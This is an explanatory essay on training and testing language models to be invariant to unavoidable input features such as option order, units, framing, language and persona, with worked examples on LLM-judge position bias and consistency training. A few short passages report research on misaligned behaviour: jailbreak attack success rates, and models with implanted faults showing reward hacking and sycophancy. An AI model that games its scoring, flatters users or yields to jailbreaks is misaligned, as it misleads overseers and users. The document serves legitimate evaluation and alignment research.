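# Making AI systems invariant to features that every input must have

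## Inputs that must take some form

A language model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to each possible reply. Many different prompts can pose the same question. Reordering the four options of a quiz question doesn't change its meaning, and neither does converting a beam's length from metres to feet. The model's reply should stay the same too, but it often changes. When something extra in the prompt changes the reply, such as a user's remark about which option looks right, developers can remove the remark, record the model's reply, and train the model to reply that way with the remark present. This method works well, but it needs a version of the prompt without the feature. Nobody can write that version for features like option order or units, because options have to come in some order and a length has to have some unit.

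### A judge and two answers

The simplest case is a language model used as a judge to score or compare answers. Judges cost much less than human raters, and their verdicts help decide how chatbots rank and which replies go into training data. Suppose a judge reads a question with two answers, X and Y, and names the better one. It picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second. These numbers are illustrative, but real judges do favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare pairs of summaries in both orders. In 908 pairs, its verdict did not follow the swap, and in 794 of those it picked the second summary both times. A judge samples its reply, so its verdict can also differ from run to run when the order stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore defines an evaluation as a random outcome that depends on the question, the two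 responses, the instructions and settings such as the order of the responses.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that separates the effect of an answer's quality from the effect of coming first. The log-odds of picking the first answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other answer's probability) equal the first answer's lead in quality plus a constant κ for position. The full model also has terms for traits such as length. When X comes first, the judge picks it with probability 0.9, so the log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. When Y comes first, the judge picks Y with probability 0.7, so the log-odds are about 0.85. Half the sum gives κ ≈ 1.52 and half the difference gives X a lead in quality of about 0.67, so position counts for more than twice as much as quality. Setting κ to zero would give X a probability of 0.66, compared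 with 0.6 from averaging 0.9 and 0.3. The 0.66 is calculated from a formula and is not the judge's reply to any prompt, so calling it the judge's real opinion would be misleading.

A tester can separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias towards its position only because the tester can show the same pair of answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias towards a trait that the answer always has, such as elaborate wording. To separate those, the tester has to write the same content with and without the trait.

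The order of the answers is an unavoidable feature, a property that must take some value in every input. A remark like "I think Y is better" is a removable cue, because deleting it leaves a complete question. A form is one version of an input, with the unavoidable feature set to one value, and the orbit is the set of all forms that count as the same underlying input. The judge's question has an orbit of only two forms, X-then-Y and Y-then-X, because one of the answers must come first.

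Invariance means that the answer stays the same whichever form of the input the model reads. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is the input, g is a change to the input and f is the model. Equivariance means that the answer changes only to match the change in form, which they write as f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. A judge comparing two answers should be invariant if it quotes the winning answer, but equivariant if it replies "first" or "second", because swapping the answers changes which word refers to the winner. The test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) therefore swaps the answers and counts the pairs for which the verdict doesn't reverse. If a test instead checked that the reply stayed the same, a judge that always replied "first" would pass, even though its verdict depended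 only on position.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, distinguish a strict and a weak version of invariance to order. The strict version requires every option to keep the same probability in every order. The weak version, which they consider more practical, requires only the top choice to stay the same. The judge fails even the weak version, since its top choice is X in one order and Y in the other. If it gave X a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, it would pass because X would be the top choice both times, even though the swap would raise Y's probability from 0.1 to 0.4.

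### Why no form is the original

You can undo any swap, and two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a collection of changes with these properties a group, and they count doing nothing as one of the changes. For two answers, the group has two members, "leave them alone" and "swap them", and swapping twice brings back the starting prompt. For three options, the group has six rearrangements. Converting metres to feet fits the same description, since one can convert back. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) defines the orbit of a prompt as everything the group's changes can turn it into. Orbits get large quickly, and a network diagram with 20 nodes has 20!, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, possible numberings.

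An orbit like this has no natural starting point. The same swap turns X-then-Y into Y-then-X and back again, so neither order is the original, even if somebody wrote one of them first. A prompt with a removable cue does have a starting point, because adding "I think Y is better" makes the prompt longer, and the shorter prompt is clearly the question itself. Wordings and languages fit the mathematics less neatly than orders do, since translating a sentence into Finnish and back usually changes it, and nobody can list every paraphrase of a question. But they also lack a natural starting point, because a question always has to be put in some words.

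Testing one form can't replace testing the others. Running the judge ten thousand times with X first gives a precise estimate of its 0.9 probability of choosing X in that order, but no information about the 0.3 probability when X comes second. A second judge, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, would produce the same results in this test. Averaged over both orders, though, the original judge favours X, choosing it with probability 0.6, while the second favours Y, choosing X with probability 0.475. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that for any procedure that samples only one form, there are two possible models that produce identical results under it but whose averages over the orbit lead to different decisions. If both models are equally likely, the procedure is wrong at least half the time.

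### Training towards a clean reference

Consistency training rewards a model for behaving alike across related inputs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes a general version, in which training minimises the average distance between the model's behaviour on one version of an input and its behaviour on another. This objective does not specify which behaviour should move towards which. Two established methods set the direction by using a clean reference, an input without the unwanted feature, and taking the model's answer to it as the target for the other inputs. In an example from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the clean prompt asks for 2 + 2 and offers (A) 4 and (B) 5, while the "wrapped" prompt adds that a math expert usually answers (B).

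Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It samples a reply to the clean prompt and then fine-tunes the model to give that same reply to the prompt with the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, express this as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. With simpler symbols than theirs, the loss is

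$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{w \in W} \log P_\theta(y \mid w), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid r).$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and θ₀ for their values before training. The clean reference is r, and W is the set of all other related prompts w. The reply y is sampled from the untrained model on r, and P_θ(y | w) is the probability that the model being trained replies to w with y. The loss falls as that probability rises.

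Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on the model's internals. As a model processes a prompt, each layer adds to a running list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). These lists are the activations that ACT tries to match:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{w \in W} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\ell,t} \big\| a_{\ell t}(w;\theta) - \text{sg}\,[\,a_{\ell t}(r;\theta_0)\,] \big\|^2.$$

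The vector a_{ℓt}(w; θ) holds the activations at layer ℓ and token t when the model with weights θ processes prompt w. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two such vectors. Dividing by N, the number of layer-token pairs, makes the inner sum an average. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", treats the clean activations as constants, so the gradient flows only through the other prompt's activations. The tokens t cover the longest ending the two prompts share, because matching activations at every position made training unstable.

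Both methods work well on removable cues. In Chua and colleagues' tests, a user's suggestion of a wrong option raised the rate at which GPT-3.5-Turbo chose that option by 23 percentage points. After BCT, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control trained on the model's own replies to clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea behind ACT in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by replacing its activations on wrapped prompts with those from clean prompts. This raised the share of questions where it resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. ACT and BCT were about equally effective against such suggestions. BCT was much more effective against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. On one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%.

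The model's reply to the clean prompt can still be bad, which makes it a poor reference for training. Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model had already refused in their clean version, since otherwise the training could have made it consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models with deliberately implanted faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits gaps in how its work is scored, but it made sycophancy worse.

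### Two orders and no reference

If BCT is applied to the judge with X-then-Y as the reference r, 90% of the targets name X, because the untrained judge picks X in 90% of samples in that order. The loss is then lowest when the judge also picks X with probability 0.9 after the swap, which makes it perfectly invariant. With Y-then-X as the reference, the judge becomes equally invariant but picks X with probability 0.3 in both orders, so Y wins. The choice of reference therefore decides the verdict, and training hides the bias because a tester who swaps the answers no longer sees any difference.

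Using each order as the reference for the other would not cancel the two biases. BCT trains only on the prompts that are not the reference, so each order would receive the other's targets. A judge that fitted those targets exactly would pick X with probability 0.3 when X comes first and 0.9 when X comes second, which reverses the original gap without shrinking it. Training each order on the replies from both would bring the two probabilities together at 0.6, but that amounts to averaging over the orbit and leaves no clean reference.

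BCT copies the judge's reply word for word, which causes another problem if the reply is "first" or "second". With X-then-Y as the reference, 90% of the targets are "first", but on the swapped prompt "first" means Y. Training would therefore push the probability of choosing X when it is second from 0.3 down to 0.1, making the bias worse. Avoiding this requires translating each answer to fit the new order, as Tahmasebi and Weber do before they combine answers from different forms. This is easy for a single word but takes more work for a page of reasoning about "the second response".

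ACT has the same problem with activations. The two prompts typically share only their closing instruction, so ACT would match activations there. The activations at the prompt's last token determine the probabilities for the first word of the reply. If they match exactly, a judge that replies with a position will reply "first" equally often in both orders, whereas a good judge would change its word, so its activations should differ between the orders. We can swap "first" and "second" in a reply, but it is much less clear how to make the corresponding swap in a vector of activations. A judge that names the winner by its content avoids this problem, but ACT then carries over the bias of whichever order served as the reference.

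Chua and colleagues list as one limitation of BCT that nobody can construct a prompt whose answer choices have no order. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore users' suggestions and then had it judge pairs of answers. Swapping the answers changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after, compared with 48% for the control. They suspect the training helped so little because the model had no explicit biasing text to learn to ignore. Since they never trained on order itself, the experiment shows only that resistance to a removable cue did not carry over to an unavoidable feature.

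Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on scores it had given to candidate responses in a single order. These scores determine which response is "chosen" and which is "rejected" when developers train another model on preferences. When the responses were put in two random orders, the chosen and rejected pair differed 87.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 86.9% after. The same method helped somewhat more on questions about a set of documents, where the rate of changed final answers fell from 22.1% to 17.7%. Training on one order's output can therefore make a model slightly more consistent, but it had almost no effect on scoring responses, the task most like the judge's.

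### Five features and the remedies that remain

Five unavoidable features recur in work with language models: order, units, framing, language and persona. Options, documents and worked examples must be given to the model in some order. A length or weight must have a unit to be expressed as a number. Framing is the choice of wording, such as whether an operation is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Every question is in some language, and the model's reply may depend on which. Every user also has a persona, and the text tends to carry signs of it even when the user never mentions age, job or background.

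The same kind of information can be removable from one prompt but not from another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist adopting a persona. They had added the persona themselves, as a list of biographical facts before the question, so they could get a clean reference by leaving the list out. A user's own background does not come as a separate list that can be deleted. Imran and colleagues point out that such features can spread across the whole text, and their rate-matching method can train on these inputs without a clean reference.

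Averaging over the alternatives means asking the judge in both orders and combining its replies, which gives X a score of 0.6. Presenting the orders at random means tossing a coin before each comparison, so X wins 60% of the time over many comparisons, but each verdict still depends on the coin. Fixing one order by convention, such as sorting the answers alphabetically, makes the order repeatable but keeps any bias that comes with that order; Frohmann and colleagues observe that a fixed order merely selects one of the order-dependent outputs. Hiding the feature means changing how the model processes its input. For example, Liu and colleagues tested a design that encodes the answers as parallel branches, so that neither precedes the other inside the model. Finally, developers can train the judge to give the same score in both orders by penalising the gap between 0.9 and 0.3, though that penalty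 alone does not determine whether the scores meet at 0.6, at 0.9 or at some other value.

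## What would count as a neutral form

Training the judge to give the same verdict in every order would be easier if one order were neutral, because the developer could use it as the reference. A form can be neutral in at least four senses: it lacks the feature, it is the default most people would use without thinking, it is balanced between the alternatives, or it yields the answer that averaging over the whole orbit would give. The first sense never applies to a feature that every input must have, and the other three often pick out different forms.

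The judge from the previous section picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, and neither matches the average of 0.6. With two forms, the average lies halfway between the two probabilities, so a form can match it exactly only if the judge is already invariant. X-then-Y does yield the same winner as the average. But suppose Y were the better answer by the same margin, 0.67 in log-odds, and the judge's bias towards the first answer stayed at 1.52. The judge would then pick X with probability 0.7 when X comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. The average would be 0.4, so Y would win, and only Y-then-X would yield the same winner. Which order is neutral in this sense therefore depends on which answer is better, and the developer is running the judge to find that out.

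Balancing the prompt doesn't guarantee the average either. The developer could print each answer twice, in the order X, Y, Y, X, which gives both answers an average position of 2.5. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last, would still favour X.

### Alphabetical order, metric units and English

Alphabetical order is a common default for lists of names, but it can still favour some names over others. If a developer sorts answers by author, Adams always comes before Young, so a judge biased towards the first answer favours Adams every time. The bias evens out only over many questions with many authors, and only if a name's place in the alphabet is unrelated to the quality of the answer. Alphabetical order also depends on language. "Dog" comes before "horse" in English, but in French "cheval" comes before "chien", so translating the list and sorting it again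 reverses the order.

Metric units are the default in most countries but not in the United States. Choosing metric still leaves several possible forms, such as 2 metres, 200 centimetres and 2,000 millimetres. Deleting the unit leaves only "2", which makes the question incomplete. Writing "2 metres (6.56 feet)" balances the two systems better, but it introduces an order, because one of them has to come first.

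English is a default in another sense, because it makes up a large share of the text that models learn from. An English prompt still has a language, and it doesn't strike a balance between languages. The English answer may also differ from the average over languages, which may be an advantage. If a model answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in ten other languages, the average leans towards the wrong answer, so a form that was neutral in the sense of matching the average would be wrong.

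### Blanking out the content

A clean reference keeps the question and removes the unwanted feature. Another approach keeps the form and removes the question. If a model still prefers one label when the prompt gives it nothing to classify, the preference must come from the model and the rest of the prompt, and a tester can correct for it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced this method for GPT-3 and called it contextual calibration. In their example, the prompt labels "Subpar acting" as negative and "Beautiful film" as positive, then asks for the label of a third text. When they put "N/A" in place of the third text, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They reasoned that it should have been 50%, and corrected later predictions by dividing by the blank scores:

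$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{P(k \mid x)}{P(k \mid \varnothing)}$$

Here k is a label, x is the text to classify, ∅ is the blank input, and ŷ is the label with the largest ratio. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. A text that GPT-3 scores as 60% positive now counts as negative, because the ratio for "Positive" is 0.60/0.618, or about 0.97, and the ratio for "Negative" is 0.40/0.382, or about 1.05. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

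The blank prompt still has a form, made up of two examples in some order, a layout and a pair of label names. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the examples, their order or the layout changes the score for "N/A". The method needs this to happen, since it tries to measure the effect of those choices. But it also assumes that an unbiased model would divide its probability evenly between the labels on a blank input, which often isn't true. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that a blank input can have a sensible answer. If the labels include "neutral", or the task is to sort posts into "hate" and "non-hate", a good model should lean towards one label, and forcing the scores to be equal penalises it for doing so. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar problem in tasks where the model decides whether one text supports another. If both texts read "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment",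 probably because they match.

Later methods use other blank inputs. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) draws random words from the texts the model has to classify. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) has GPT-4 write meaningless inputs, because having no information differs from having neutral sentiment. The results include "A message without purpose.", "123abc" and a row of slashes. Even a blank input has to take some form, and these forms differ widely, so both methods average over many inputs instead of relying on one. Zhao and colleagues had already averaged over three.

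Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested the original method on newer models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes/no questions. On four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points and made the bias worse. On the social science questions, the distance between the model's letter choices and an even split rose from 0.038 to 0.386, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points.

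Bhatt and Ivanova's own correction replaces the blank with real questions, chosen so that each label is correct equally often, and subtracts each label's average log-probability over those questions. This balances the content, and it usually reduced bias more than the blank did. However, the correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of transfers to a different prompt format or model, and in 22% of transfers to a different dataset. A neutral point measured this way therefore usually applies only to the model, type of question and format used to measure it.

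### Wording that states both outcomes

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) included a neutral wording in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, a study of high-stakes advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes, and combined each with four probabilities of success and three wordings to make 2,880 prompts. In one scenario, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not, and the neutral wording puts the "estimated probability of a positive outcome" at 60%.

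This neutral wording is plainer than the gain wording, but it names the same outcome and gives the same number. It is a reasonable default for stating a probability, but it isn't balanced. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and treat comparisons with it as secondary. They don't report where its answers fell, so their results can't show whether those answers lay between the answers to the other two wordings or matched the answers to the gain wording.

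Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each prompt. In 6,644 groups, the same model gave valid answers to all three wordings of the same scenario at the same probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of these groups, or 32%. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups. The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and in another 681 it was from "yes" to "uncertain". The share of groups with different recommendations ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, repeated runs of one wording disagreed 7% of the time, while gain and loss runs disagreed 34% of the time.

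In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues also tried a balanced wording, replacing the probability sentence with one that gives both the 60% chance of a positive outcome and the 40% chance of none. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. Any single wording would have had much the same result, because the gain and loss prompts would become the same text, leaving only the differences between repeated runs. Using the loss wording for every prompt, for example, would also have made the recommendations agree, but the advice would have been more cautious throughout. The drop therefore doesn't show that the balanced wording is neutral.

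Testing whether a balanced wording yields the average of the gain and loss wordings requires comparing answers to all three. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, did this with Chinese medical students, 404 of whom gave valid answers. The students chose between radiotherapy and riskier surgery with better long-term survival, on a scale from 1 for radiotherapy to 6 for surgery. Among those advising a patient, the mean was 3.41 with outcomes described as lives saved, 2.16 with lives lost and 3.03 with both. The balanced mean was about 0.25 above 2.79, the midpoint of the gain and loss means. Judging by the spread of answers and the size of the groups, the standard error of that gap is about 0.2, so the balanced wording may have leaned towards the gain wording or may have matched the average. Among students choosing for themselves,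 the wording made no significant difference.

In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) showed survival curves, mortality curves or both to 451 people awaiting jury duty. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than people in the other two groups. This again puts the balanced version closer to the gain version. Language models may not respond as people do. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found that letting models read cards with both wordings narrowed the gap between gain and loss but rarely closed it.

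### Users with no stated preference

Leaving the user undescribed seems to be the closest a prompt can come to omitting the feature, but a model asked what that user would choose still has to choose something. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a reference prompt stating that no information about the user's preferences was available, and found that models still favored some options over others. The models therefore attributed preferences to the user that the prompt did not state.

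Ren and colleagues' main experiment tested whether an explicit statement of "no preference" does better. The prompts described a user and asked the model to choose on that user's behalf. One question offered two phone cases, alike in price and fit, one bright tangerine and one muted pewter. The researchers changed the user's attitude to risk and checked whether the model's choice of colour changed too. They ran this test with no mention of colour taste, with a stated taste for vivid or muted finishes, and with a statement that the user has no consistent preference. Other questions paired patience with a taste for audible feedback. The researchers counted a choice as shifted if changing the trait moved the probabilities of the two options by more than 0.15.

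Ren and colleagues ran 477 test cases on five models with publicly available weights. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.6% of cases shifted with a stated taste, compared with between 37.7% and 76.3% with "no preference". They call this difference the neutrality gap. The 477 cases reuse only 40 question texts with different settings, so the result might have depended on those texts, but it held on 160 newly written questions. On those, 51% to 81% shifted under "no preference", and at most 1 in 320 comparisons per model shifted under a stated taste. Stating "no preference" also rarely changed the direction of a shift. Of the 1,240 cases where a choice shifted both with and without the statement, 1,237 shifted the same way both times.

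Ren and colleagues require only that, when a user has no preference between tangerine and pewter, the choice between them doesn't depend on attitude to risk. Such a user could pick pewter every time. The models failed this requirement, even though it is weaker than requiring an even split. In 515 of 800 evaluations, a model reported the user's stated neutrality with at least 90% accuracy but still shifted its choices.

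The researchers traced much of the shift to the moment when the model compares the options. Blocking its attention to the risk description at that point cut the shifts by 72% to 88%, but also removed nearly all of the intended effect on questions about risk. By contrast, a stated taste pushes the model so strongly towards one colour that the risk description can hardly change the result, while "no preference" adds almost no push either way.

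This matters when researchers use simulated users to estimate the effect of a trait. Across 60 investment questions, simulated risk-seeking users chose the volatile fund more often than cautious ones, by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and 69.5 points when it was muted. The prompt stated that the user had no colour preference and that the colours were random. Three of the five models produced large gaps of this kind, and the other two produced almost none.

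### Why a default can have its own effect

The general argument against treating a default as neutral is that every input has some value of the feature, and some values appear more often than others in the training data, so the default has an effect of its own.

The first premise is true by definition for order and language. It is weaker for persona, since a short prompt may reveal very little about the user, though Ren and colleagues' results suggest that models fill in the missing details.

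Whether the second premise holds is an empirical question, and the answer varies between features. English text far outnumbers Finnish text, but there is no reason to think that training data put one arbitrary answer before another more often than after it. Judges still favour answers in a particular position. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new texts negative after three positive worked examples followed by a negative one. So a form can have an effect without being more common than the alternatives, and the conclusion doesn't always need the second premise.

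Uneven data don't necessarily lead to uneven answers. A model could see far more lengths in metres than in feet and still learn to convert between them perfectly. The best evidence that uneven data can affect answers comes from label names. On a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the frequency of a label's name on the web correlated with how often GPT-3 chose it (r = 0.67). That is a moderate correlation in an old model, and it concerns answers rather than forms of a question. So there is reason to expect a default to have an effect, but measuring its size requires testing the other forms.

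### Neutral for a stated purpose

A critic could accept all of this and reply that a form only has to be neutral for a stated purpose, not in every sense. Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, makes this case for medicine. He answers the claim that every expert must choose a frame by pointing out that a doctor can tell a patient that 90% of people are alive five years after surgery and 10% are dead. Giving both numbers avoids hinting at a recommendation. A patient can reasonably take a doctor's wording as a hint, because in experiments he cites, 80% to 94% of participants chose the survival wording when the alternative to the treatment had lower survival. Gigerenzer adds that framing effects tend to disappear when people get the full information. Similarly, when co-authors are listed alphabetically, readers who know the convention won't infer from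 the order who did the most work.

I think this objection is right about communication, and it is right about much of testing too.

 

A tester can check whether order matters by comparing any two orders. Neither has to be neutral, just as the Celsius scale gives correct temperature differences even though its zero is arbitrary.

The objection doesn't help with training. With X-then-Y as the reference, the judge would still learn to pick X 90% of the time, even if an impartial rule like alphabetical order had put X first. To justify that target, the developer would have to know that the answer is right or that it matches the average. Checking the average means running the other forms, and the developer could then use the average itself instead of a neutral form. A neutral form could still save computation if it matched the average closely on a sample of questions and the developer then used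 it alone on the rest. Bhatt and Ivanova's failed transfers suggest that the developer would have to repeat the check for every new model, prompt format and dataset.

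## Order and units: forms that are exactly equivalent

A comparison between two forms of a question is easiest to interpret when the forms are provably equivalent, because any difference between the answers is then a fault in the model rather than a sensible response to a different question. Changes of order and units come closest to this. The same n options can be listed in n! orders, and units have exact conversion factors, since a foot is 0.3048 metres by definition.

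Four options can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in 3,628,800, so testers usually try only a few orders. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotate the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) so that each option appears in each position once. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses the original order, its reverse and six random ones, without assuming that the original is the least biased.

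### Judges that compare two answers

*BayesJudge* also ran the swap test on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three judges compared summaries of news articles and replied with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. The judge's preference changed after the swap in 908 pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study's main dataset has 1,000 pairs, so the rates are about 91%, 33% and 14% if this comparison used all of them. The judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most probable reply, so random sampling explains little of the inconsistency.

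The judges also differed in how strongly they favoured one position. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second in both orders for 794 pairs, and the one shown first in both orders for only one pair. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *BayesJudge* fits a constant for position to each judge, much like the κ of Xu and colleagues. For two equally good summaries, the fitted values imply odds in favour of the second of about 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 to 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The preference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too small to distinguish from none.

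The direction of the bias may depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini had the opposite bias, favoring the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

The newest judges are much less sensitive to order. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and also sent each original prompt twice. The effect of order is the share of verdicts that changed after the swap minus the share that changed on repetition. For two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it was 37 percentage points for one and 21 for the other. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, it was at most 6. These judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, whereas those in *BayesJudge* replied with one letter, so the improvement since Claude Haiku 4.5 may come partly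 from the prompt.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight were biased by position, with an effect of 8 points for Jev 1.13 and 24 for Tev1 4B, although every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. One of the eight, Perplexity Decider, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, which showed almost no position bias when it wrote explanations as an ordinary judge. The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuning, the missing explanation or the way of reading out the verdict caused the larger bias.

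Verdicts flip most often on close calls. Across most of the bias tests that Lukassen and colleagues ran, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. The model with the constant κ predicts this for order, because swapping the answers reverses the more probable verdict only if the better answer's lead in quality is smaller than κ. A judge can therefore look almost invariant on pairs with a clear winner and still be unreliable on pairs of similar quality, which are often the pairs developers need a judge for.

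### Multiple-choice questions

With more than two options, their order can affect a model's answers in two ways. The model may favour certain positions or letters, which makes it more accurate when the correct answer is there. Its answers may also change when the order changes, without favouring any position overall. The flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, includes both effects.

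Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the position of the correct answer. They put the correct answer at A for every question in MMLU, then at B, C and D, and compared the best and worst accuracy. When models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 and left GPT-5.2's unchanged. DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning, reduced its gap further. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, with exceptions such as Qwen3-235B, whose gap of 12.1 points when answering directly was nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B. Results in English don't always carry over to other languages. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese.

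A model can be about equally accurate wherever the correct answer appears and still change many of its answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng tested four smaller or older models on 1,140 MMLU questions. At least one of the four rotations of the options changed the answer to 20% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose the correct answer almost equally often in every position, with a standard deviation between positions of only 0.42 points. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering cut its standard deviation from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but the share of questions whose answer changed fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

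Flips seem to come mostly from uncertainty. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that the flip rate falls as accuracy rises (rank correlation −0.947). The lean was much less correlated with accuracy (−0.333) and was more closely related to the model's preference for particular option symbols. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers, but 25% to 30% of small models' answers. The small models' answers changed from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

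Low flip rates on easy tests are weak evidence of low flip rates on hard ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the four models that Hanna and Feng tested flipped their answers on only 6% to 30% of questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study of four models in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%.

When a question has no correct answer, a model can't use knowledge to overcome the effect of option order. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost the same way in both orders, while the choices of conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, depended strongly on the order. After comparing related open models, they concluded that training in mathematical reasoning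 was a key difference between the two groups. Small order effects can also persist across many answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model choosing among five randomly ordered responses to crises picked the first 22.1% of the time in 29,580 runs, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a strong position bias in one of the newest models, GPT-6 Luna, on one image task.

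### How order changes the model's processing

In each layer of a language model, a step called attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from the tokens in the input. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask limits this mix to the token itself and the tokens before it. If answer X comes before answer Y, the model processes X without information about Y, but processes Y with information about X. Swapping them reverses this, so the activations for both answers change even though their text stays the same.

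The mask can favour early tokens. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token is unchanged, the second is half first token and half second, and the third is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer, the third token averages these three results and becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this build-up and finds that deeper layers increasingly favour early positions.

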